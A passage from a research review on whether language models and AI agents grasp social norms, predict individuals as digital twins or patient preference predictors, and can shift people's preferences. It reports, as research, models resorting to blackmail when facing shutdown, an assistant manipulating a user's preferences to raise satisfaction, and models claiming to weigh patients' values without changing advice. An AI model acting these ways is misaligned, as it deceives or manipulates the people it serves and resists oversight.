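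The researchers also repeated the comparison with individual respondents. In the average society, GPT-5 came closer to the local norm than 55% of respondents did, and Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the four models on this measure, came closer than 82%. GPT-5's figure ranged from 5% in one society to 94% in another. These results aren't strictly comparable with those from the US study, which used different scenarios and a different scale, but they suggest that the near-perfect scores in that study don't carry over to the rest of the world.

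The models' performance varied a lot by behaviour. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviour that respondents associated with vulgarity. One possible reason is that people write about cultural differences in sexual manners but hardly ever about differences in how people talk. If so, this is a problem for service work, which consists largely of talking. For example, a hospital's scheduling agent needs information on whether it is rude to ring a patient's daughter instead of the patient, and probably not much has been written about that.

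The models' errors were smaller for richer and more developed societies, but most or all of that pattern disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. UMass (2026) reports that the older GPT-4o also estimated the moral concerns of Western nations more accurately. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to those it gave for Australia. If a hospital in Brazil uses a model without naming the country, the model may therefore roughly follow what it takes to be American norms.

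### Did newer models do better?

GPT-5.4 came out after GPT-5 but did no better at telling societies apart. Its compression was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.49), its correlation across societies was slightly lower (0.24 against 0.27), and it beat 46% of respondents in the average society, against 55% for GPT-5. After the correction for noise, the two models' correlations were almost identical, at 0.33 and 0.32.

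This comparison is uneven because GPT-5 did some reasoning before every answer, while GPT-5.4 ran with settings under which it did none. Eriksson and colleagues warn against ranking the models for this reason, and GPT-5.4 would quite possibly have done better if it could reason. The four models also weren't the latest when the paper appeared. The researchers acknowledge help with the manuscript from GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which they didn't test.

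In the US study, GPT-5's estimates correlated slightly better with American ratings than GPT-4.5's did, but their average error was larger, at 0.81 points compared with 0.68. So neither study shows steady improvement from one OpenAI model to the next. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge of norms comes automatically with general capability. A firmer conclusion would require testing many more models with the same settings.

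The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. For 26 of the societies, the researchers had a survey from about twenty years earlier, and they asked each model to estimate ratings for both periods. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of scenarios. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 65%, did better.

### Asking in the local language

All the main prompts were in English, so the results may understate the models' knowledge. For example, a model may have been trained on a lot of Turkish text about Turkish manners, and a question in Turkish might bring out what it learned. The researchers tested this with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the survey's own translations.

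Changing the language helped somewhat. Correlations across societies rose by between 0.04 and 0.12, and the missing variation shrank by between 22% and 69%, depending on the model. But some of the added variation did not match the survey. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 41% of the survey's spread to 82%, while its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29, so it separated the societies much more strongly but hardly more accurately. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a check, because respondents in both countries had filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models could reproduce the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. The variation added by changing the language may partly come from a different way of using the rating scale.

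Eriksson and colleagues leave open why the compression happens. The models may know little about particular societies, know more than the prompts draw out, or have the right idea but be bad at turning it into numbers. The researchers did rule out a general tendency to give middling ratings, since within each society the models' ratings were more spread out than people's. They also checked whether the survey's unrepresentative samples were to blame, as on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. Asking GPT-5 specifically about students' norms and comparing its answers with students' ratings raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

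The explanations have different practical consequences. If a model only has trouble giving accurate numbers, a hospital could show it a few dozen real ratings from local patients and expect its other predictions to improve. If the model doesn't know the local norms, it can't learn the rest from a few dozen ratings, and the hospital would need a proper survey to give it an explicit model of what patients expect.

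### What people expect of a machine

The norms discussed so far apply to people. An AI agent also needs to know what people will accept from an AI agent, which isn't always what they accept from each other.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied this with two games that economists use to measure fairness. In the dictator game, one player receives £10 and decides how much of it to give to another, who has no say. The researchers described all 11 whole-pound splits to 1,153 people in the UK. Half of them read that a person had chosen the split, and the other half that a person had left the choice to a language model. Participants rated how socially appropriate each split was, and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer in their group. The bonus gave them a reason to report the norm rather than their own opinion.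 (This is close to the task that the participants in the US norm study never got.)

Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice in both groups. But they rated every split from giving nothing to giving £7, 8 of the 11 splits, as less appropriate when it came from a language model. The gaps were modest. The largest, for giving £4, was about a third of one step on a four-step scale.

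The gap was almost the same size for the equal split. Participants judged even the language model's best choice less appropriate than the same choice by a human, so the model couldn't have done as well as a person by choosing a better number. They seem to have objected partly to the delegation, and if so, a model with perfect knowledge of how people should share money would still get the same reaction.

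In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the first player's offer, leaving both with nothing. In one study, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse. They thought it no less appropriate for a language model to refuse on a person's behalf than for the person to do so. They thought it more appropriate to refuse a generous offer if it came from a language model rather than a human, but didn't think the same of stingy offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a machine to be too free with the money of the person it works for.

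It would be hard to infer this combination of views from norms about how people treat each other. Participants accepted a machine that turned down unfair offers but were less happy with one that made the offers, and they objected to both stinginess and excessive generosity. A language model learned most of its social norms from text about humans dealing with humans, and people have had much less time to write about what they will accept from an AI agent. A hospital would therefore have to ask its patients what they will accept from software. They may resent software deciding who goes first, even if they would accept the same decision from a human planner, but be happy for software to stop a surgeon from moving a friend up the queue.

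These differences are small, come from two artificial games in two rich Western countries, and concern what people call appropriate, not what they do. Borthakur and colleagues found a different pattern when they had people play repeatedly against an AI, in an experiment that Niszczota and Antoniou discuss. People refused the AI's low offers more often than a human's, and its high offers less often. The setting may matter too. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when people in mixed groups got only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, cooperation depended on how the group behaved and not on whether a partner was labelled as an AI. It's too early to list the norms for machines, but the evidence is good enough to show that nobody should assume they match the norms for people.

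### Who objects, and how strongly

A norm also comes with expectations, which researchers call metanorms, about what happens to people who break it. Most patients probably think it's wrong to get an earlier operation by phoning every day, but that doesn't mean anyone in the waiting room will confront a person who does it.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 871 Americans on 450 everyday violations, such as a man wearing his friend's underwear. Participants predicted how friends and relatives, acquaintances, and strangers would react. They expected friends and relatives to do nothing in 22% of cases, acquaintances in 38% and strangers in 60%. Six language models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, answered the same questions.

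The models predicted more punishment than people did, overestimating both gossip and confrontation. They were least accurate about strangers, who participants thought would mostly mind their own business. When asked what observers should do, the models favoured gossip less and open confrontation more, while people still preferred restraint. Several models also predicted near-certain punishment once an observer felt moderately angry, whereas people's expectations rose more gradually with anger. In the 90-society study, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable, on average, than respondents did, which hints at the same severity.

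Rai and colleagues offer possible causes: outrage is more common in writing than in life, and developers may have trained models to give decisive answers or to condemn bad behaviour openly. They didn't test these explanations. Their human data also record how people expected others to react, not how others actually reacted, and people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If they did so here, the gap between the models' predictions and real reactions is larger than the gap measured.

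The error could do some harm. A patient who asks a chatbot whether ward staff will be angry about a missed appointment may be told yes and stay away. A hospital that uses a model to predict public reactions to its rules may adopt stricter ones than anyone wanted.

### Norms that nobody wrote down

Training text can't contain every norm, because many are local. A new nurse learns within days which doctor hates interruptions and which chair belongs to whom, mainly by watching other people get told off. Two recent experiments used arbitrary rules that no model could have read about to test whether language models can learn this way.

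*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put an agent into a simulated café or shop with a hidden rule, for instance that customers may leave only by a certain door. The simulated customers sometimes broke the rule, and a red cross then appeared on them for everyone to see. After 200 steps, the agent had to run its own errands without breaking the rule, and the best model succeeded in 55.3% of trials. The models could learn from their own punishments but made little use of other people's, so they had to break the rule themselves before they could improve. A scheduling agent that learned this way would have to cancel a patient's appointment for the third time before it learned that the patient minds a third cancellation.

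In the second experiment in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried to join a group with a secret rule, such as using a made-up word in place of "because". The group ignored anyone who broke the rule. The models often failed to learn it unless the researchers added a component for inferring norms. When the group also had habits that nobody enforced, the agents copied those along with the rule, even when the researchers penalised needless copying. The newcomer was a small model, so the strongest agents may do better. But an agent could make the same mistake in a hospital. The Dutch planner gave frequent callers earlier dates but disapproved of their calling, and an agent that learned by watching would probably mistake the habit for the norm.

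### What a prediction can't show

GPT-4.5 can't have come so close to 555 American averages in a prediction study by luck, so the model must contain the information, and a plain question is enough to elicit it. A bad score is harder to interpret, because the model may know more than the question elicited. Neither a good score nor a bad one shows how a model will act when it is doing a task and nobody has asked for a prediction.

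Häggström makes this point about a blog post by three of the US study's authors, which he thinks moved from claims about whether a model knows norms to claims about whether it is inclined to follow them. He mentions experiments in which models facing shutdown resorted to blackmail, and has little doubt they knew this was against social norms. He also quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with the examinations of imperial China, which selected officials for their essays on Confucian ethics. Those examinations rewarded people who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, whether or not they lived by those ethics.

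The US study explicitly asked the models to predict other people's views rather than give their own, so a model's score didn't depend on whether it would follow the norms itself.

Li and colleagues come closer to measuring conduct, because they design each errand so that the shortest route breaks the rule, then count violations. An agent that breaks the rule may have misunderstood it rather than chosen to break it, so they also run one model with the rule stated outright. A hospital that tested its agent on third cancellations would also have to state the rule first, because otherwise a failure might only mean that the agent didn't know it.

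## Can a model stand in for a particular customer or patient?

A hospital's scheduling agent could correctly predict that most patients would accept an operation at two days' notice, yet be unable to predict whether the next patient on its list would. The tests of everyday norms asked models for a group's average rating, so they show little about how people within the group differ. Firms and researchers have tried to predict individuals' answers with digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. So far, twins are fairly good at predicting what people in general will answer, but much worse at predicting how one person's answers will differ from another's.

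### How people build twins, and what for

The simplest way to make a digital twin of someone is to put a lot of information about them into a language model's prompt. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) worked with Americans who had already spent about two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The researchers gave the model one person's complete answers, about 128,000 characters, and then had it fill in a new questionnaire as that person.

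Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, instead collected everything individual users had posted on the discussion site Reddit. When one of their twins has to choose between two computer monitors, the software first looks up that user's most relevant posts and shows them to the model.

They wanted the twins for conjoint analysis, a standard market research method that uses people's repeated choices to work out how much weight they give each feature of a product, as the Dutch survey did for patients' claims to surgery. This is slow and expensive, tired participants start taking shortcuts, and some kinds of customer are hard to recruit. Twins don't get tired, and a firm can question them again whenever it changes the design. Interviews are expensive too. Professional moderators can charge $200 to $400 an hour, according to *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and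 Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Investors have put $100 million into Simile, a start-up that sells simulations of people.

A hospital could test a new cancellation policy on thousands of twins to see the overall reaction, and the twins would only need to be right on average. But if it used one patient's twin to predict whether that patient would take a slot on Thursday, the twin would have to be right about that particular patient.

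### The Columbia tests

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran 19 new studies and registered the plan for each in advance. The studies measured 164 outcomes, from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. In all, 1,784 people took part, and their twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

To calculate accuracy, the researchers divide the average gap between the person's and the twin's answers by the length of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers.

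| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 sounds decent until one sees that random answers score 0.629. All the personal data together added only 0.014 to what the model achieved with none, and the difference between the full twins and the demographic ones could easily be chance. The full twins did better on correlation, but 0.20 is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (The model with no personal data scores above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

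A model can score well on accuracy without distinguishing between individuals. Suppose three patients rate their keenness as 3, 4 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that always predicts 4 is off by 1, 0 and 1, or two-thirds of a point on average. The scale spans 6 points, so the model's accuracy is 1 − (2/3)/6 = 0.889, but its output doesn't show which patient is keenest. A second model that predicts 4, 5 and 6 is off by a full point every time and scores only 0.833, but it ranks the patients correctly, so it would be more useful to a hospital with one spare slot to offer.

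The researchers also identified five ways in which the twins distorted people:

- Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers of the model with no personal data than to those of the people they represented.
- Stereotyping: the full twins' answers were closer still to those of the twins that had only demographic facts.
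- Representation bias: the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- Ideological biases: the twins had a higher opinion of other people's fairness than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- Hyper-rationality: the twins knew facts that people didn't, and more often gave the answer that a textbook would call rational.

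If hospital managers used digital twins of their patients to find out whether the patients minded software choosing their operation dates, the twins' answers might well show less concern than the patients' own. The answers would also be least reliable for poorer patients.

The correlation was low partly because the 500 questions apparently didn't contain much information about how people would answer the new ones. The researchers also trained a conventional prediction program on the same personal data, using other participants' real answers to each new question. Even with 650 people's answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins achieved about the same correlation as this program did with 180 people's answers, without using any answers to the new questions. That could be useful to a firm that wants a rough idea of who will like a product before asking anyone.

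### Why other studies look more favourable

The best-known favourable result comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who in 2024 built agents from two-hour interviews with over 1,000 Americans. The agents reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with 85% relative accuracy. Relative accuracy is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, because people don't always repeat their answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers and an agent matches 68%, the agent's relative accuracy is 85%.

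*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives later figures for these agents. They reached 83% from the interviews alone and 86% with survey answers added, while agents that had only demographic facts reached 74%. So the interviews helped quite a bit more than the 500 questions did in the Columbia tests. But Deng and colleagues point out that the interviews covered many of the same subjects as the test, including political views, values and family background. That overlap makes the test easier for the agents.

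Deng and colleagues tried to avoid this overlap. They interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors, then tested the twins on adverts that the interviews hadn't mentioned. Adding the interviews and some personality scales to demographic facts raised the accuracy of the twins' ratings from about 0.73 to 0.74. The twins also became somewhat better at ranking marketing claims in the same order as the participants they represented, though the improvement was clear in only one of the two groups.

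A model can also score well on relative accuracy without distinguishing between people, like the model that always guesses 4. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalysed four public datasets in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They compared each set of twins with a crude baseline, which predicted that everyone would give the average of other people's answers to the question. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In one of them, the original test of the twins that Peng and colleagues later used, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own consistency and the baseline reached 92.6%.

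This comparison is slightly unfair to the twins, because the average requires other people's answers, which a firm with a new question doesn't have, and the twins don't need them. Still, the result shows that a high accuracy score, even a relative one, is not evidence that a twin captures what is particular to the person.

People are much more predictable than their twins suggest, as long as someone has asked them the question before. Ahn and colleagues tested whether people are simply unpredictable, using a survey that had put the same questions to the same people twice, about four weeks apart. They measured how far each answer was from the average answer to that question. About 61% of the variation was stable, meaning it showed up both times. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as with a person who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. The twins captured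 about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers captured 58%.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's own results are harder to dismiss, because their twins clearly captured something about individuals. The researchers built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. The best accuracy was 0.788, and the best correlation was 0.590, three times the Columbia figure. For one of their models, adding personal data raised accuracy by up to 10.8 percentage points compared with the same model without it.

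The twins' predictions may be of limited use to a hospital, though. The researchers picked the test questions at random from the same survey, so the twins' data already included answers on closely related subjects. Over half of the test questions concerned migration, housing or work, and only 3.8% were about attitudes, values and personality. It's much easier to work out from someone's other answers whether they rent their home than whether they would rather wait for a particular surgeon. The result is encouraging for firms that want to fill gaps in their customer records, but it is weaker evidence that a twin can predict a preference the person has never expressed.

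Xuan and colleagues report that their Reddit twins predicted real users' preferences with 87.73% accuracy. Here too, the twins could draw on what people had written about similar products. The high accuracy may also reflect agreement among the users. If nearly everyone prefers the sharper of two monitors, a program can do well by always choosing it.

### Do newer models know people better?

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1 overall. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared old and new models more directly. They asked models to predict how warmly American Democrats and Republicans rate each other, and how warmly each side thinks the other rates it. This task should suit digital twins, since a person's party is obviously relevant and the models had that information.

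GPT-5.4 predicted the gaps between the parties much better than the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini, with an average error of 23.3 points compared with 44.8. But its average correlation with individuals, after allowing for party, was only slightly higher, at 0.222 compared with 0.190. A newer version of the Chinese model Qwen also did better than an older one on the group gaps, but slightly worse on individuals. In this test, progress in AI improved predictions about groups much more than predictions about individuals. Models released since GPT-5.4 might do better.

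*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people. It found convincing results for only a few combinations of model and trait. The most convincing model was GPT-4, an older model.

Specialised training may help more than general capability in predicting individuals. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to predict individuals' answers and choices, using about 1.4 million examples. Across 29 kinds of behaviour, its accuracy was 0.504, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. (These scores aren't comparable with the Columbia ones.) Part of this gain could come from predicting average answers more accurately. But Chiron's estimates of people's personality and mood also correlated better with their own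 reports, at 0.390 against 0.320 to 0.353, so it probably learned something about individuals.

Extra training doesn't always help. Ahn and colleagues studied two twin models whose developers had trained them further on people's survey answers. Both became worse at predicting how a particular person would answer a particular question. One produced a more realistic spread of answers, which may have made it look more lifelike, but it assigned many of those answers to the wrong people.

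A hospital that wants to know who would take a short-notice slot would often find it easier to ask patients when they join the waiting list, and record their answers, than to build twins of them. The record would be a very small explicit model and could go out of date, but it would probably predict better than a twin made from a patient's personality test. Deng and colleagues found that twins got better at predicting a person's ratings of one advert when they were given the person's response to a similar one.

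### Patients who can't speak for themselves

The case for predicting patients' preferences is strongest when they can't state them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman who is still in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no advance directive, a document recording which treatments a person would want. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want artificial feeding to continue.

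In many countries, the family of a patient who cannot decide should make a "substituted judgment". *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into two parts, the question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this is what ought to happen. A predictor can help only with the first part.

Families misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases, according to *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in planning for future care. When it's medically unclear which treatment is best, families predict those wishes only slightly better than chance, according to Earp and colleagues. The patient's wishes matter most in these cases because, as *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* points out, if one treatment were clearly best, everyone could default to it. Relatives also find these decisions very stressful,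 and may feel that they alone are responsible for whether someone lives.

The first proposed remedy was to predict a patient's wishes from a survey. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and the first formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would rely on a survey of many people's age, education, religion and so on, and of the treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

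Rid and Wendler also helped write the newer proposal, which Earp and colleagues call the P4. It would be a language model further trained on material by or about the patient, such as emails, social media posts, health records and past treatment decisions. It would predict which treatments the patient would want and how they would want others to make the decision, for example how much say the family should have. It would also estimate how sure the patient would be and how much they would care. The family and doctors would still discuss the decision, with the prediction as one more thing to consider.

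### Objections to predicting a patient's wishes

Critics of the original predictor argued that it could be accurate and still fail to respect the patient. Suppose most women of this patient's age and education would refuse the feeding tube. Her age and education may help predict her choice, but they wouldn't have been her reasons for it. On the strictest version of this view, a decision made for her should rest only on considerations she would have weighed herself. Earp and colleagues reply that the P4 would learn from her own words and choices, so its predictions would reflect her reasons and values more directly.

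The twin experiments weaken this reply, which works only if the model picks up what is distinctive about the patient. In the Columbia tests, twins given 500 personal answers behaved much like twins given 14 demographic facts. If the P4 did the same, it would in effect be the old predictor, and the old objection would still apply. The problem would also be harder to notice, because the P4 might sound like the patient.

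Some patients might also object to the use of any algorithm. Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict these objections too, but using an algorithm to find out whether a person would object to it seems somewhat circular. They would ideally get the patient's permission in advance, and would honour a request to leave out data such as posts from ten years ago. If the patient never gave permission, a relative could give it instead. That seems harder to justify for private emails, which the patient may have had good reasons to keep from the family.

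Another objection is that the patient's wishes shouldn't be the only consideration, since the decision also affects the family. Earp and colleagues don't take a stand on this, but they suggest that deep conflicts between the patient's wishes and the family's interests may be uncommon, because most people care about their family's wellbeing and would take it into account themselves.

It is also unclear how well a P4 would work. Earp and colleagues knew of no one who had built or tested one. Their closest evidence was that language models further trained on academics' writings, including those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, could imitate their style and arguments. They argue that a P4 would only need to be somewhat more accurate than families, who do little better than chance. This is a fair standard, but imitating a philosopher who published a great deal is easier than predicting what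 someone would want in a situation they never wrote about.

A P4 could learn from people's posts and emails, or from their answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, asked while they are well, perhaps during a check-up. The questionnaire version would probably be more accurate. Ahn and colleagues found that twins picked up far more of what was distinctive about people's views on public policies than about their other answers, possibly because the twins' data was more relevant to policy. People's own earlier answers worked better still.

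But a patient who has answered detailed questions about feeding tubes has come close to writing an advance directive, and the family could just read the answers. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes this objection in its title and proposes a different AI tool. The objection seems too strong as a general rule. Answers about a feeding tube might help a model predict the patient's wishes about a ventilator, even if the patient never mentioned one, and relatives who disagree about what the answers imply might welcome a second opinion. Researchers could test on healthy volunteers whether the model predicts such wishes better than relatives do.

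Even a perfect prediction of what a patient would want wouldn't always settle how to treat them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes a second common standard, the patient's best interests, which means choosing what would most promote the patient's wellbeing. In the country where *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* was written, doctors deciding on resuscitation have to consider the patient's best interests but don't legally have to follow the patient's care plan.

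### Acknowledging a preference without acting on it

Most patients can say what they want, so a model that advises their doctor doesn't have to guess their wishes, but it still has to take them into account. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did so.

Basu used two short cases based on notes about real patients. One described a cancer patient on chemotherapy who had no regular doctor, and the other a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added to each case either one of 12 statements by the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than its length, or a note that the patient had stated no preference. The models recommended a treatment and rated it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

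Whenever the patient stated a preference, all four models reported that they had acknowledged the patient's values. Their recommendations changed much less consistently. Basu measured how far each rating moved from the one the model gave when the patient had stated no preference, and divided this by 4, the length of the scale. The average shift was 0.13 for Gemini, 0.16 for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Claude and 0.27 for DeepSeek. Eight of the 12 stated preferences implied that treatment should become more or less aggressive. For these, DeepSeek's ratings always changed in the implied direction, compared with 75% of the time for GPT-5.2 and Claude and 62.5% for Gemini.

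Basu also describes the movement as "3% to 7%" of the maximum, which doesn't match the study's index. The ratings moved by about 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible 4, which is 13% to 27%. Dividing by 4 twice gives 3% to 7%.

Even the correct figures probably make the models look less responsive than they were. A model that starts at 2 can only move down by 1 point, so a patient who wants gentler treatment can't produce a shift of 4. The average also includes four statements that gave no reason to expect a more or less aggressive recommendation, such as a wish to be more involved in decisions. A doctor wouldn't completely change the treatment of a patient with chest discomfort because of one sentence either. The models' failures to shift in the expected direction are more worrying, since it's hard to think of a good reason for a patient's wish for less risk to leave the advice unchanged or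 make it riskier.

This pilot study used two cases and ran each combination once. The models rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked whether a 4 was more aggressive than a 3. The models could easily rank in a different order on another pair of cases. Still, the study gives a reason not to rely on a model's statement that it has considered a patient's values. DeepSeek changed its advice the most, yet it was the only model that didn't always say the patient's values had influenced it.

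Basu then tried several ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the chest case. When it listed the patient's values before answering, its recommendations moved slightly less. When it scored each treatment against several criteria, a simple kind of explicit model, its recommendations shifted in the right direction for five of the eight statements instead of four. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

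The models also differed when the patient had stated no preference. GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. If larger studies find the same difference, the first treatment a doctor hears about for such a patient could depend on which company's model the hospital bought.

A hospital can check for this problem without knowing how the model works. It can run the same case with and without the patient's statement, then ask clinicians whether the difference between the two recommendations makes sense. The same check would work for scheduling. An agent might write to a patient that it has taken into account that she lives alone, then give her the date it would have given her anyway. The hospital would find out that her living situation made no difference only by running the schedule again without that information.

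## What if people's preferences change, or the system changes them?

A patient may tell a hospital in January that she wants a new knee as soon as possible, then say in June that she can live with the old one. If an AI agent schedules her surgery, it matters why her answer changed. She may have adapted to her condition, the hospital may have worded the question differently in June, or the agent may have kept sending her messages about how well people manage without surgery. A very good model of her might have predicted both answers, but the hospital would still have to decide which one to act on.

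### Where new preferences come from

People's preferences often change without any influence from an AI system. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how this happens. Teenagers care more about novelty and their friends' approval, while older people put more weight on close relationships. People also plan to wait for a larger reward, then take a smaller one once it is near.

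Illness can change preferences too. Someone who can no longer hike may come to care more about gardening, and sincerely say that they don't miss the hills. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to the options available. If a hospital takes adaptive preferences at face value, it will give the least to patients who have learned to expect the least, and some patients who wait long enough will stop complaining because their expectations have fallen. But if it overrides those preferences, it tells people who have accepted their condition that they don't know what they want.

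Other preferences form when somebody asks about them. Kanwal and Tran point out that people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are identical. People's answers also depend on the order of the questions, and on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. A hospital that asks patients whether they would take a slot at short notice may therefore help to create the preference it records. This is less of a worry for patients who already have firm views.

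A system can also change people's preferences through what it shows them. In a randomised study before the 2018 US elections, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. Such effects may build up across a population. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how a system's recommendations can end up in the data used to train later systems, which makes users more alike and serves them less well.

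### Which version of a person should the system serve?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a takeaway. It's unclear whether the assistant should respect her earlier plan or her present wishes.

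In a second version of the story, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

More knowledge of Alice wouldn't solve this problem, which arises even though Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system has complete information about what she wants at each stage and how its actions would change it. Better prediction could make the problem worse, because the assistant could more accurately predict which soothing message would work on her. A hospital that rewarded its agent for patients' satisfaction would face the same risk, since the agent could raise satisfaction by persuading people that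 they don't mind waiting instead of by shortening waits.

### A model in which the reward can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the system can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

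Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic reward Markov decision process. They add a set of cognitive states, written θ, which cover anything that affects how a person judges things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. A single step then works like this:

1. The world is in state s, and the person is in cognitive state θ.
2. The system takes an action, a.
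3. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of each combination of a new world state, s′, and a new cognitive state, θ′.
4. The step gets a score, which may differ depending on whether R_θ, R_θ′ or some other reward function supplies it.

The transition rule also updates θ, so an action can change how the person will judge later actions. But the model doesn't specify which reward function should score each step. If one policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, the paper calls the case normatively ambiguous, and someone has to choose a standard for comparing policies.

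Suppose a system chooses one of two news feeds to show a reader for three days. The informative feed scores 6 a day and doesn't change the reader's tastes. The gripping feed scores 4 a day by the reader's original tastes, but after day one it changes those tastes, and by the new ones it scores 10 a day.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative feed (tastes never change) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
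| Gripping feed, by the original tastes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Gripping feed, by the tastes held each day | 4 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Gripping feed, by the final tastes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The informative feed is better by the reader's original tastes, but the gripping feed is better by either of the other standards. Nobody disputes the facts about the reader, so which feed is better depends only on the choice of standard.

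The 24 also depends on the assumption that a point on the old scale is worth the same as a point on the new one, because it includes both day one's 4 and day two's 10. If the gripping feed has only made the reader more excitable, the higher scores may not reflect any real gain.

The result also depends on the length of the trial. Scored by the tastes held each day, the gripping feed has a lower total over one day (4 against 6) but a higher one over two (14 against 12). Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the system can change a person's reward function once and permanently. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that maximises this total will cause the change, as long as it plans far enough ahead.

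### Eight standards for the same two feeds

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the standard, each amounting to a different notion of alignment. The table applies them to the two feeds, assuming the reader's tastes would have stayed the same without the system.

| Notion | What scores each day | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The tastes held that day | Gripping, 24 to 18 |
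| Final reward | The tastes held at the end | Gripping, 30 to 18 |
| Initial reward | The tastes held at the start | Informative, 18 to 12 |
| Natural shifts reward | The tastes the reader would have had without the system | Informative, 18 to 12 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The tastes held that day, but the system may not alter how tastes develop | Informative, because the gripping feed breaks the rule |
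| Myopic reward | The tastes held that day, with no thought for later days | Informative, 6 to 4 |
| Privileged reward | Whichever tastes the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers |
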